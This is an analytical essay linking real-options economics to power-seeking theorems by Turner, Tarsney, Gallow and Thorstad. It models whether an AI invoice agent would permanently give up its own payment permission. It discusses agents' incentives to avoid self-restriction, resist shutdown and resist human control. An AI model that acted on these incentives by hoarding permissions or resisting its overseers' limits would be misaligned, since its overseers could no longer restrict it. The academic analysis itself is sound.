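McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solve the problem for a project whose value V keeps fluctuating. Its percentage changes are random, and the firm always knows the current V but never the future one. The firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to obtain the project, and it cannot get the cost back. In the form that Pindyck gives, and that his book with Dixit made familiar, the firm should invest once V reaches

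V* = I × β / (β - 1),

where

β = 1/2 - (r - δ)/σ² + √([(r - δ)/σ² - 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the payout rate and σ is the volatility. With r and δ both at 4% a year and σ at 20%, the middle term is zero and β = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 2) = 2. V* is then 2I, so the benefit must be twice the cost.

For a one-way limit, V is the present value of everything the agent expects to gain from the restriction, and I is the value of the permission it gives up. The other three terms determine how far V must exceed I.

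The payout rate δ is the limit's yearly benefit as a share of V, which the agent misses by waiting. It is higher for a limit that mainly protects against attacks happening today than for one that guards against a distant danger. As δ approaches zero, the loss from waiting disappears and the agent never tightens. As δ grows very large, the agent must choose between tightening now and never tightening, and the bar falls to the ordinary rule that benefits should exceed costs. An agent that ignores the risk of being attacked will act as if δ were lower than its owner thinks it is.

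Volatility σ measures how much the value of the limit swings in a typical year. Higher volatility raises the bar because it makes a large regret more likely.

The interest rate r is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. With the payout rate held fixed, a higher r makes a cost that the agent pays later cheaper in today's terms, and so encourages delay. The formula gives the following bars:

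| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4% | 1% | 20% | 6.4 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 2.8 |

McDonald and Siegel reach the opposite conclusion about the interest rate. When they raise it from 2% to 5%, with a variance (σ²) of 0.02 and no expected growth in V, the bar falls from 2.00 to 1.56. They hold the growth of V fixed, so a higher interest rate also means a higher payout rate, and the benefits forgone by waiting matter more. Whether an impatient agent will tighten sooner therefore depends on what else changes with its impatience.

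These are annual rates, but the bar depends only on the ratios of r and δ to σ². An agent that works for a few weeks therefore faces the same bar as a firm that plans over decades if r, δ and σ² are all higher for the agent by the same factor.

The basic formula treats the cost as known, which is unrealistic for a permission whose usefulness also changes. McDonald and Siegel show that the relevant volatility is then that of the ratio of benefit to cost. If both have a volatility of 20%, the bar in the base case rises from 2.0 to about 2.6 when they move independently, but stays at 2.0 when their correlation is one half. The correlated case may suit the invoice agent better, since a busy month makes its payment permission both more useful and more dangerous.

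McDonald and Siegel also allow for the project's value suddenly dropping to zero, which in their version affects the bar in the same way as a higher interest rate. For the invoice agent, this could happen if the firm closes the account, leaving nothing to protect. A 5% yearly chance of this lowers the bar in the base case from 2.0 to about 1.6, because an agent that waits may miss the benefit.

An agent that waits for V to reach the bar may never tighten. McDonald and Siegel note that this can happen whenever the expected growth of V is less than half its variance. In the base case V has no expected growth, so the chance that it ever reaches the bar is its current value divided by the bar. An agent whose benefit now equals its cost therefore has only a 50% chance of ever tightening, and one whose benefit is 1.5 times its cost has a 75% chance.

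The result depends on the assumption that volatility never declines. If the agent's work is steady enough that each month's news moves its estimate less, the bar will fall, and a factor of two probably overstates how long the agent will wait before tightening.

### When the effect weakens or fails

If the agent will learn nothing by next month, waiting is worth 0.4 and tightening now is worth 1.4, so it tightens despite the irreversibility. It may also tighten now if it expects to learn only a little. Suppose that next month it will get a forecast of which suppliers the firm will have, and that the forecast is right with probability q whichever suppliers those turn out to be. If the agent tightens only after a favourable forecast, waiting is worth 0.6 × q × 4 - 0.4 × (1 - q) × 5, or 4.4q - 2. This exceeds 1.4 only if q is above about 77%. A forecast that is right 75% of the time would therefore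 help an agent that had already waited, but it would not justify waiting.

The effect may also fail when an agent gains information by committing, as Saphores and Carr note. Suppose the invoice agent can find out how it will manage without payments only by giving some of them up. The agent then learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 0.4. If the limit is all or nothing, the agent tightens now because that is worth 1.4, although what it learns will come too late to use.

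If the agent can instead permanently give up a tenth of its payments and learn everything from that, it gets a tenth of 1.4 plus nine tenths of 2.4, which is 2.3. Irreversibility still discourages giving up all the payments, but the agent now has a strong reason to give up a small share.

Small steps also matter when the agent learns nothing from them, because it can apply the bar to each step separately. Suppose giving up four permissions would bring first-month gains of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. Each permission has the same prospects for next month as before, and the same news settles all four. Together they bring 7.5 now, which is less than the expected loss of 4 × 2 = 8, so an agent that must give up all or none keeps them all. If it can decide on each separately, it gives up the two with gains above 2.

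Splitting a limit into steps can also lead to less restriction. If the last gain were 4 instead of 3, the package would bring 8.5 and the agent would give up all four permissions. If it decided on each permission separately, it would still give up only two.

It is also harder to prove that learning discourages tightening when limits come in degrees. The original results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry covered all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates a more general condition that Larry Epstein gave in 1980. Let x be how far the agent tightens now, let ξ be the probabilities it will assign to the possible outcomes once it has learned more, and let J(x, ξ) be the best payoff it can then expect. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J in x, which is how much a little more tightening now changes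 that later payoff. An agent that will learn more tightens no further now than one that will learn less if this slope is concave in ξ, and at least as far if it is convex.

This is because better information spreads out the agent's later beliefs, moving its probability for the good outcome from around 60% towards 0% or 100%. Averaging a concave function over more widely spread values gives a lower result, so an extra step of tightening looks worse.

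The two-period example satisfies the condition. Let p be the agent's later probability that the suppliers are patient. Being restricted next month is worth 4p - 5(1 - p), or 9p - 5. If this is positive, the agent would tighten next month anyway, so having already tightened makes no difference. If it is negative, having already tightened forces the agent to take the loss. The slope is therefore the smaller of 0 and 9p - 5, which is concave in p. Without learning, p stays at 0.6 and the slope is 0. With full learning, the slope is 0 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4, which averages to -2, so learning raises the bar by 2.

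Epstein's own counterexample concerns saving. A person divides her wealth among three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return her remaining savings will earn. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open, so if the irreversibility effect held, someone who expects to learn more would save more. She does if she is willing to shift consumption between periods, but she saves less if she strongly prefers steady consumption. Learning will help her divide her money better later, so she spends some of that expected gain now to keep her consumption steady.

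Narain and colleagues argue that such failures are uncommon. They show that two conditions other economists had presented as necessary for the irreversibility effect are only sufficient, so the effect can occur without them. In simulations that separate a dislike of risk from a preference for steady consumption, they find that the preference for steady consumption causes the failure in the savings problem. They regard that problem as a special case because its benefits in one period are poor substitutes for benefits in another.

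Narain and colleagues' defence of the effect is less convincing in another of Epstein's examples, a firm that must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Learning can make the firm buy more machinery or less. They reply that which choice is more flexible also changes. Having few machines lets the firm produce a wider range of output when workers can easily replace machines, and having many does when they cannot. Measuring flexibility by output preserves the effect but makes its predictions harder to apply without a detailed model of the firm.

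When a limit can only be tightened, it is clearer which choice is more flexible, because an agent that has tightened less can always tighten more. The savings problem is the more relevant exception. An agent that cares much more about avoiding a bad month than about having a very good one might, like Epstein's saver, tighten further when it expects to learn. An agent that only adds up the money it saves its firm each month would not behave this way.

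In all these cases, the agent loses only the limit's benefits while it waits. But if waiting can do irreversible harm, as with pollution that stays in the environment for centuries, it also closes off options.

### How many agents end up restricted

A higher bar means fewer agents tighten at first, but those that do cannot undo it. Over time the second effect can outweigh the first.

In one example, a large number of agents face the two-period problem, with first-month gains spread evenly from 0 to 4. Each agent gets good news with probability 0.6. If the limit is reversible, all of them tighten in the first month. The 40% that get bad news then loosen it, which leaves 60% restricted. If the limit is one-way, only the half with gains above 2 tighten in the first month. In the second month, 60% of the other half get good news and tighten too, so 80% end up restricted.

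| Rule | Restricted at first | Restricted later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 100% | 60% |
| One-way | 50% | 80% |

If the two periods are equally long, the one-way rule still produces less restriction in total, because 50 + 80 is less than 100 + 60. The totals are equal when the later period is two and a half times as long as the first, and the one-way rule produces more when the later period is longer than that. The payoffs of +4 and -5 already cover the whole later period, so lengthening it in this comparison does not change what the agents decide.

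A designer who cares mainly about the early weeks, when an agent is new and its owner knows little about it, would therefore get more protection from the reversible rule. Even in the long run, the extra restriction under the one-way rule may be unwelcome, because every additional restricted agent is one that tightened early, got bad news and would now loosen the limit if it could. These agents make up 20% of the total. An agent's expected payoff is 2.9 under the one-way rule and 4.4 under the reversible rule.

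The result also depends on how many agents have gains above the bar. If the gains were spread from 0 to 2, no agents would tighten a one-way limit at first and 60% would do so later. Irreversibility would then delay restriction but never increase it. If the gains were spread from 2 to 4, all the agents would tighten immediately and stay restricted, and irreversibility would discourage none of them.

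In *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, Abel and Eberly (1995) study the same tension in a firm that can buy capital but never sell it. Demand for its product fluctuates around a rising trend. They compare the firm's expected capital with that of an identical firm that can sell its capital at the price it paid. Irreversibility makes the first firm require a higher return before it buys, which they call the user-cost effect. It also leaves the firm holding capital it would like to sell when demand falls, which they call the hangover effect. Dismissal costs create a similar tension for employers, who may hire fewer people but also let fewer go.

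At first, only the user-cost effect operates, because the firm has made no purchases it could regret. The hangover effect then builds, and in the long run it multiplies the firm's expected capital by 1 + σ²/(2μ), where μ is the growth rate of demand and σ is its volatility. In the cases studied, this factor is always less than 2.

Irreversibility can raise or lower a firm's expected long-run capital, depending on which effect is larger. With an interest rate of 10%, demand growth of 2.5% and volatility of 20%, a firm that can't reverse its investment starts with about 67% of the capital of one that can. The hangover effect multiplies this by 1.8, so its expected capital ends up 20% higher than the other firm's. With growth of 9% and volatility of 42%, it starts with only 43%. The hangover effect nearly doubles that, but its expected capital remains 14% lower in the long run.

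In the many-agents example, the one-way rule always leaves at least as many agents restricted in the second period as the reversible rule does. All the news has arrived by then, so agents that waited have no reason to keep waiting. Abel and Eberly's firm, by contrast, keeps facing new uncertainty, so the bar for each further purchase stays high. Agents that give up a permission under a one-way limit are likely to resemble the agents in the example if their work settles down, and the firm if their work keeps changing.

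## Do theorems about power-seeking cover an agent's own limits?

How much irreversibility raised the bar for the invoice agent depended on its payoffs. A more general argument would show that avoiding one-way limits is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring money. Keeping options open is plausibly another such means, and a one-way limit removes options for good.

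Two sets of theorems make this idea precise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves its theorems for Markov decision processes, while *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees. Neither paper discusses an agent that gives up one of its own permissions. Turner and colleagues apply their results mainly to agents that people might switch off, and Tarsney applies the theorems to survival, information and resources. The theorems extend to self-restriction only if tightening a limit meets their conditions.

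### Measuring what an agent could do

Turner and colleagues call their measure POWER. It starts from a single goal, which in a Markov decision process is a reward function R that gives each state a number. V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect under R if it starts in state s. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future.

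The next step is to average over many goals, drawn from some probability distribution D. Turner and colleagues then make two corrections. They subtract R(s), because the agent collects that reward for already being in s and has no control over it. They also multiply by (1 - γ)/γ, which turns a discounted total into an average per step and stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

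POWER(s, γ) = (1 - γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) - R(s)],

where E is the average over goals drawn from D. If every state had a reward of 0.6 under every goal, every state's POWER would be 0.6.

Suppose the invoice agent can settle into any of three routines while it holds its payment permission. It can pay each bill on arrival, pay all bills at the end of the month, or draft payments for a person to send. After it gives up the permission, only drafting is left. Each routine is a resting state, meaning the agent can stay in it forever, and each has a reward drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The highest of n such draws is n/(n + 1) on average. With the permission, the agent can pick the best of three routines, so its POWER is 3/4. Permanently giving up the permission lowers its POWER by 1/4, to 1/2.

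That is a large drop relative to POWER's possible range. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that with rewards of this kind, every state's POWER is at least 1/2 and less than 1. The loss shrinks quickly as the agent has more routines to choose from. Giving up one of n routines lowers POWER by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is 1/12 for an agent with three routines and about 0.009 for an agent with ten.

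The formula finds the best plan for each goal and then averages the results, as if the agent learned its goal before choosing. POWER is therefore closely related to option value. An agent that had to pick a routine before learning any of the rewards would expect 1/2 however many routines it had, so the permission adds 1/4 only because the agent can learn the rewards before it chooses. An agent might really be in this position if its principal won't tell it what the firm wants until next month. Turner's dissertation models a similar situation, in which an agent does not yet know its objective and maximizes its expected performance over the plausible ones.

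An agent that already knows its goal has no reason to care about POWER as such. If drafting serves that goal best, the agent loses nothing by tightening its limits. The distribution D then describes an outside observer's uncertainty about the goal, so whether tightening reduces the agent's POWER depends on what the observer assumes. If every goal in D rewards only drafting, giving up the permission leaves the agent's POWER unchanged.

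### What reversibility does to the loss

One of Turner and colleagues' results ties the loss to irreversibility itself. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ in one step with certainty, and back again in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) - POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c - b)(1 - γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent loses at most 0.01 from a limit that it can lift in one step. It loses 25 times as much from the one-way limit in the example.

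The proof relies on the agent's ability to return from the worse state to the better one in one step. That step brings a reward of at least b, and afterwards the agent is as well placed as if it had never left. A single step carries only 1 - γ of the total weight, so the agent loses at most (c - b)(1 - γ). The bound holds for every distribution over goals whose rewards stay between b and c, so it does not depend on a guess about what the agent wants.

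Many limits take longer to lift. Applying the same argument k times shows that an agent loses at most (c - b)(1 - γ^k) from a limit it can undo in k steps. The exact loss is often smaller. If, after tightening, the agent must go through k restricted steps in which it has no choice and then gets back all three routines, the loss is (1 - γ^k)/4, according to a formula in Turner's dissertation for the effect of delay.

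| How long the limit lasts | Loss of POWER, discount factor 0.99 | Loss of POWER, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| 10 steps | 0.024 | 0.163 |
| 30 steps | 0.065 | 0.239 |
| 100 steps | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Forever | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A limit that lasts 30 steps is almost as bad as a permanent one for the less patient agent, but about a quarter as bad for the more patient agent. As γ approaches 1, the loss from any temporary limit falls to zero, while the loss from the permanent one stays at 1/4.

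Turner proves a general version of this for γ = 1, where only the long run counts. If the agent can eventually get from s to s′ with certainty, then s has at least as much POWER as s′. If it can also get back, the two are equal. In an environment without chance events, POWER falls only if the agent permanently loses access to some long-run pattern of behaviour that would be best for some goal. A perfectly patient agent therefore loses no POWER from a restriction it can eventually lift, however long that takes.

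Tightening leaves a perfectly patient agent's POWER unchanged only if the agent is certain to get the permission back, which matters when the principal decides whether to restore it. Suppose the firm's owner will restore the permission on request with probability 0.8 and will otherwise refuse forever. Tightening then reduces the agent's POWER by 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. If the owner often says "not today" but is sure to agree one day, the agent loses nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose owner grants each day's request with probability 0.1 loses at most about 9% of its POWER.

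### From an average goal to most goals

An average can mislead because a few goals that depend heavily on the permission could account for most of the loss. Turner and colleagues therefore also count goals. They take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say an inequality holds for "most" goals if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions satisfy the inequality as satisfy its opposite. They apply the same test to distributions over reward functions.

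Suppose the owner asks the invoice agent, once, whether it will keep its payment permission or give it up for good. The state records whether the agent has the permission, so drafting with it and drafting without it are different resting states. Keeping the permission leads to three resting states, and giving it up leads to one. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in a state reached by keeping the permission, so a sufficiently patient agent keeps it under three quarters of the assignments. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to keep the permission or give it up, because the next state is equally likely to have the higher reward under either choice.

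Turner and colleagues prove three results that generalize this example.

The first (Proposition 6.6) compares the POWER of two states. It describes each plan by how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state. Suppose swapping the labels of some pairs of states can make every plan worth following from the restricted state match one available from the unrestricted state. Then the unrestricted state has at least as much POWER under most goals, at any discount factor. The opposite claim, that the restricted state has at least as much POWER under most goals, fails if the unrestricted state also offers an unmatched plan that is uniquely best for some goal.

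A one-way limit meets this condition if it only removes actions. The required relabelling swaps each state in which the agent has the permission with the otherwise identical state in which it has given the permission up. Any plan open to the restricted agent then matches one in which the agent keeps the permission but never uses it. This argument restates the earlier proof that removing options never helps, and it has the same weakness of assuming that nobody treats the agent differently because of the limit.

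Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, and its conditions are stricter. The plans that begin with keeping the permission must include a relabelled copy of those that begin with tightening, and an agent that tightens must never be able to return to the state in which it made the choice. Keeping then leads to at least as much POWER under most goals. Only a one-way limit meets the second condition. For keeping to be optimal under most goals as well, the agent must have no other way to reach the states that follow the choice. The owner's single question meets this requirement, but would not if the agent could ignore the question, pay another bill, and reach the same restricted state by tightening tomorrow.

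A modeller can also break the conditions by accident, by representing delay in the obvious way, as a "wait" action that returns the agent to the same state. A policy in these theorems assigns one action to each state, so an agent that waits once will wait forever. In reality, waiting would preserve every later option, but in this model it is a single plan of doing nothing. That plan contains no copy of what the agent could do after tightening its limits, so the proposition doesn't apply. To apply it, the modeller has to make keeping the limits and tightening them lead to two different new states.

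The "keep" branch of the fork may include chances for the agent to tighten its limits later. An agent that keeps the permission today and tightens its limits next week then falls under the "keep" branch. The theorem can therefore support the prediction that an agent will not tighten its limits now, but not that it never will.

Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, and so ignore anything temporary. It compares sets of long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares a state with any pattern worth following outside the two sets, then under most goals the agent does best by ending up in the larger set. The fork meets these conditions too. A corollary applies to the most severe limits, which leave the agent with one resting state. Under most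 goals, an agent that maximizes average reward will not end up in any particular resting state if it can reach others.

If an agent that maximizes average reward can still give up a permission later, it loses nothing by delaying for any finite time. Keeping the permission for now is therefore optimal under every goal, including goals best served by giving it up.

### Counting states and taking detours

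The figure of three quarters depends on which states the modeller treats as separate. If drafting with the permission and drafting without it are separate states, some of the shuffled goals reward the permission itself, or its absence. If the agent cares only about what happens to the bills, both kinds of drafting have the same reward, so tightening is never strictly better than keeping. When the three routines have different rewards, tightening ties with keeping in one third of the shuffled cases and is worse in the rest.

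The count also depends on how many states the modeller includes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how to reverse the count for shutdown by replacing the single shut-down state with a large network of harmless ones. A limit that only removes actions is less vulnerable to this. If a modeller splits drafting into ten versions for the restricted agent, the unrestricted agent must get the same ten, since it can also draft in all those ways. The count becomes 12 to 10, compared with 3 to 1 before. Keeping still wins, but under only 55% of the shuffled goals, and the loss of POWER falls from 0.25 to 0.014. For a pure limit, the theorems therefore give a fairly robust direction for the tendency but little information about its strength.

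An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that goes north can then settle in any of three places, while an agent that goes north-east can settle in only two of them. In the limit of perfect patience, the states they reach have POWER of 3/4 and 2/3, respectively. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because one of the two places it leads to is usually the best of the three, and going north first would be a detour.

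A limit could have the same structure. Suppose an agent that keeps its payment permission must pass a week of security checks before it can start any of its three routines, while an agent that gives up the permission can start two of them immediately. Giving up the permission lowers the agent's POWER but suits most goals. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 do not settle this case, because every outcome the agent can reach without the permission is also one it can reach with it.

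### How far the original claims go

Turner and colleagues are best known for their conclusion about shutdown, which their models often represent as a state the agent can never leave. Average-reward maximizers avoid such a state under most goals. Self-restriction is a milder version of this, since the agent loses only some of its future choices. Their closest example to self-restriction is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because that would strictly reduce the available options. They also remark that the kind of forks their theorem requires seem reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

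"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves results about optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The paper notes that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. It also notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, whereas its theorems count every reshuffling of a reward function's values across states equally. A firm that wants its invoice agent to accept limits would choose the agent's goal deliberately, so the count does not measure how likely that agent is to seek power.

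Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality. It covers decision-makers whose choices move from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one when someone changes a parameter, such as their goal. In one example, the decision-maker reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks the smaller set only if the number is 1, so it picks the larger set for five of the six numbers without optimizing anything. The result does not cover a "stubborn" decision-maker, which picks the smaller set whatever its parameter. An agent built to accept every one-way limit, regardless of its goal, would be stubborn in this sense.

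### Lotteries instead of states

Tarsney drops the assumption that a goal is a sum of rewards over time. In the model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, where its choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

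Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must give an equally likely function. Any region with positive volume in the space of possible functions must have positive probability. Functions that rate every outcome the same must have probability zero, so the agent almost surely cares about something. An agent that is indifferent between two options picks one at random.

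Suppose a bill can be paid today, paid at the end of the month or never paid. An agent with permission to make payments can bring about any of these outcomes, or choose among them with any probabilities. If it gives up the permission, it can only leave a draft for a person to send. Suppose first that this person never opens the drafts. The restricted agent then has only one lottery, in which the bill is certain to go unpaid. The unrestricted agent could also choose that lottery by doing nothing.

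Tarsney calls this relation inclusion, meaning that every lottery available on one branch is also available on the other, which also has others. He proves that a random agent is then strictly more likely to take the branch with more lotteries, but not certain to. If the agent ranks one of the two payments as the bill's best outcome, which happens with probability 2/3, it keeps the permission. If it ranks non-payment best, it is indifferent between the branches and tosses a coin. It therefore keeps the permission with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6, provided it never rates two outcomes exactly equal.

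The result is stronger if the restricted agent leaves the outcome to chance. Suppose the person who receives the draft pays today with probability 0.5, pays at the end of the month with probability 0.3 and forgets about it with probability 0.2. The unrestricted agent can reproduce these odds or shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, so it can do slightly better whatever it prefers. Tarsney calls this condition interiority, because the restricted agent's lotteries lie strictly inside the set of lotteries available to the unrestricted one. When this condition holds, a random agent keeps the permission with probability 1.

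The agent would even accept some risk to keep the permission. If the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to it, being restricted is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it would accept up to a 35% chance that the bill would never be paid.

Both versions of the example require the tightening to be irreversible. If the agent could take the permission back before anyone acted on the draft, it would have the same lotteries after tightening as before, and a random agent would be equally likely to choose either branch.

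Inclusion also means that tightening can never benefit the agent, so the theorem applies most clearly to agents that would gain nothing from a reversible limit either. If such an agent keeps its permission, that is not evidence that irreversibility deterred it from restricting itself.

### When the limit buys something

An agent may restrict itself to get something in return. For example, the owner might grant access to the second bank account only to an agent that can no longer send money. The restricted agent can then reconcile the two accounts, which the unrestricted agent cannot do, but it can no longer pay bills. Neither agent's set of lotteries contains the other's, so inclusion and interiority rank neither above the other. Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely if ever face options that these two relations rank, because most choices involve trade-offs.

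He therefore tries looser relations that, like Turner and colleagues' theorems, allow outcomes to be relabelled. If one branch's lotteries include a copy of the other's with the outcomes reshuffled, a random agent is at least as likely to take the branch with more lotteries, but not necessarily more likely. In his counterexample, one branch gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Compared with the single lottery, both of these shift probability from the first outcome to the second, so an agent takes this branch only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, which is true of half of all random agents. A random agent is strictly more likely to take the larger branch if the copy lies in the interior of the larger set of lotteries.

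Once relabelling is allowed, the theorems can favour self-restriction. Suppose an agent can bring about either of two outcomes if it keeps a permission, or any of three different outcomes if it gives the permission up. If no two outcomes are equally good, an agent with random preferences has a 3/5 chance of finding its best outcome among those three. It will therefore restrict itself more often than not, because doing so gives it more options.

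In other cases, no general ranking is possible. Tarsney proves that no rule for ranking every pair of situations by power can always identify which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence, which the invoice agent could face as follows.

The firm will pick one of ten suppliers at random. The agent can raise one supplier's chance to 1/4 by paying it early, which leaves the others with 1/12 each. The owner offers to let the agent veto one supplier if it permanently gives up payments. Each of the other nine would then have a chance of 1/9.

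| The agent's goal | Expected utility if it keeps payments | Expected utility if it takes the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Nine suppliers are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 11/12 | 1 |
| One supplier is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

An agent that is easy to please gives up payments to rule out the one bad result, while an agent that is hard to please keeps them to promote the one good result. Either goal is possible even if we know nothing about which supplier the agent favours. Which choice is more common depends on how many agents are easy to please, and Tarsney's three conditions don't specify that.

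Tarsney argues that the problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position is attractive for almost any goal, so the agent would seldom trade it away unless it could expect nearly as good a result without it. Permission to pay a small firm's bills gives far less control, so an observer needs to know something about the agent's goals to predict whether it will trade that permission for a veto.

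## Which agents does the reasoning describe?

Theorems about power-seeking describe tendencies across many possible goals, but the invoice agent has specific goals that come from its designer and training. How well a count of possible goals predicts the agent's behaviour depends on how it acquired its own goals.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers the extreme case where an observer knows nothing about what the agent wants. A function D represents the agent's desires by giving each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. Gallow treats D as a random draw that meets three conditions: every outcome has the same expected value, each outcome's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it, and learning how much the agent likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

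Under these conditions, an agent making a one-off choice between any two acts is equally likely to prefer either. If the invoice agent had no decisions to make after choosing whether to keep or surrender its payment permission, it would be as likely to prefer surrendering it as keeping it. Any bias towards keeping it must therefore come from the choices that follow.

Gallow illustrates such a bias with a row of prizes. Each day the agent either takes that day's prize, which ends the game, or waits for the next one. Every plan except taking the first prize begins with waiting. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The probability is the same whether the agent picks a plan and sticks to it or decides afresh every day, although Gallow warns that in other problems the size of the bias may differ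 between these two kinds of agent.

A permanent limit resembles taking the first prize. Gallow lets an agent care about how it reached a result as well as about the result, so each plan counts as a separate outcome. If the limit is permanent, the agent with three routines has three plans that keep the permission and one that gives it up. It therefore tightens with probability 1/4, the same as in the count of reshuffled goals. If it could take the permission back, four of its seven plans would begin with tightening, because it could then go on drafting or loosen the limit and follow any of the three routines. It would then tighten with probability 4/7.

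Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. It appears when the draws follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every outcome. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to outcome W, the measure of how little the act leaves to chance is

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²).

This measure of predictability is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An unpredictable act mixes outcomes the agent likes with outcomes it dislikes, so its expected utility tends to be middling and it is seldom the best act available. In Gallow's worked case, the agent picks the most predictable of three acts about 38% of the time, the next about 33% and the least predictable about 29%.

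The two biases can have opposite effects on whether an agent adopts a permanent limit. The limit removes choices, but an agent that can only draft may find its future easier to foresee. Gallow's assumptions give the following probabilities for the agent with three routines.

| What the plans leave to chance | Probability of tightening |
|---|---|
| Tightening could lead to any of four outcomes, and each routine to only one | 17% |
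| All four plans are equally predictable | 25% |
| Tightening leads to one outcome, and each routine could lead to any of four | 35% |
| Tightening leads to one outcome, and each routine could lead to a vast number | Just under 50% |

Predictability can nearly double the chance of tightening but cannot raise it above 50%, because even an outcome that is certain has only a 50% chance of being better than average. Tightening also remains possible when its outcome is unpredictable, since Gallow proves that an agent choosing among n acts picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n-1), which is 12.5% when n is four.

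A limit may also make the future less predictable. The invoice agent's drafts go to a person, and the agent may be less able to predict what that person will do with them than what it would have done itself. Both biases then discourage tightening.

An agent biased towards having more choices may still risk losing the ones it has. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and that faces the same choice again each time it survives. Stopping is a single plan, while playing leads to many, so an agent with random desires is biased towards playing. Similarly, the invoice agent might accept a one-in-six risk of permanently losing its permission if keeping it led to further decisions.

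Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow that the incentive to resist human control doesn't depend on random desires. If an agent has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, and sees no benefit in being overruled, anyone who might revoke the goal along the way lowers the agent's expected success. A similar argument applies to a permission that the goal requires. An agent whose settled goal is to send payments itself loses by giving up the ability, and showing this doesn't require counting other goals. However, Clark concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, isn't enough for a prediction. The argument also doesn't cover agents that are unsure of their objectives, since they may prefer to defer.

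### Useful is not the same as pursued

In his statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad objects to this inference. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow makes a related point about effort. Being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he is not going to spend his life trying to become one.

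This objection is weaker against the argument about one-way limits. Robbing a bank takes effort and harms other people, whereas an agent keeps a permission by not using the command that gives it up. Thorstad is also mainly arguing against a far more ambitious claim, that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

His point that agents have several goals at once carries over better. A single utility function can combine many goals, so the theorems still apply to the combination, but the extra goals can change which choice is best. In the two-period example, the agent would tighten immediately only if the first month's gain exceeded 2, and the gain was 1. If the agent also valued its owner's peace of mind that month at 1.5, the gain would be 2.5 and it would tighten. Irreversibility would discourage tightening as much as before, but the added goal would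 outweigh that discouragement.

Thorstad's criticism of counting goals is harder to answer. Turner and colleagues' theorems compare an agent's values with reshuffled versions of them, and Thorstad calls such comparisons "motivationally inert". An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most reshufflings of its values would favour staying on, but this does not affect its decision.

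The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with reshuffled values. Thorstad doubts this of a capable agent with reasonable training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at -100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoided becoming one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

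### What training changes

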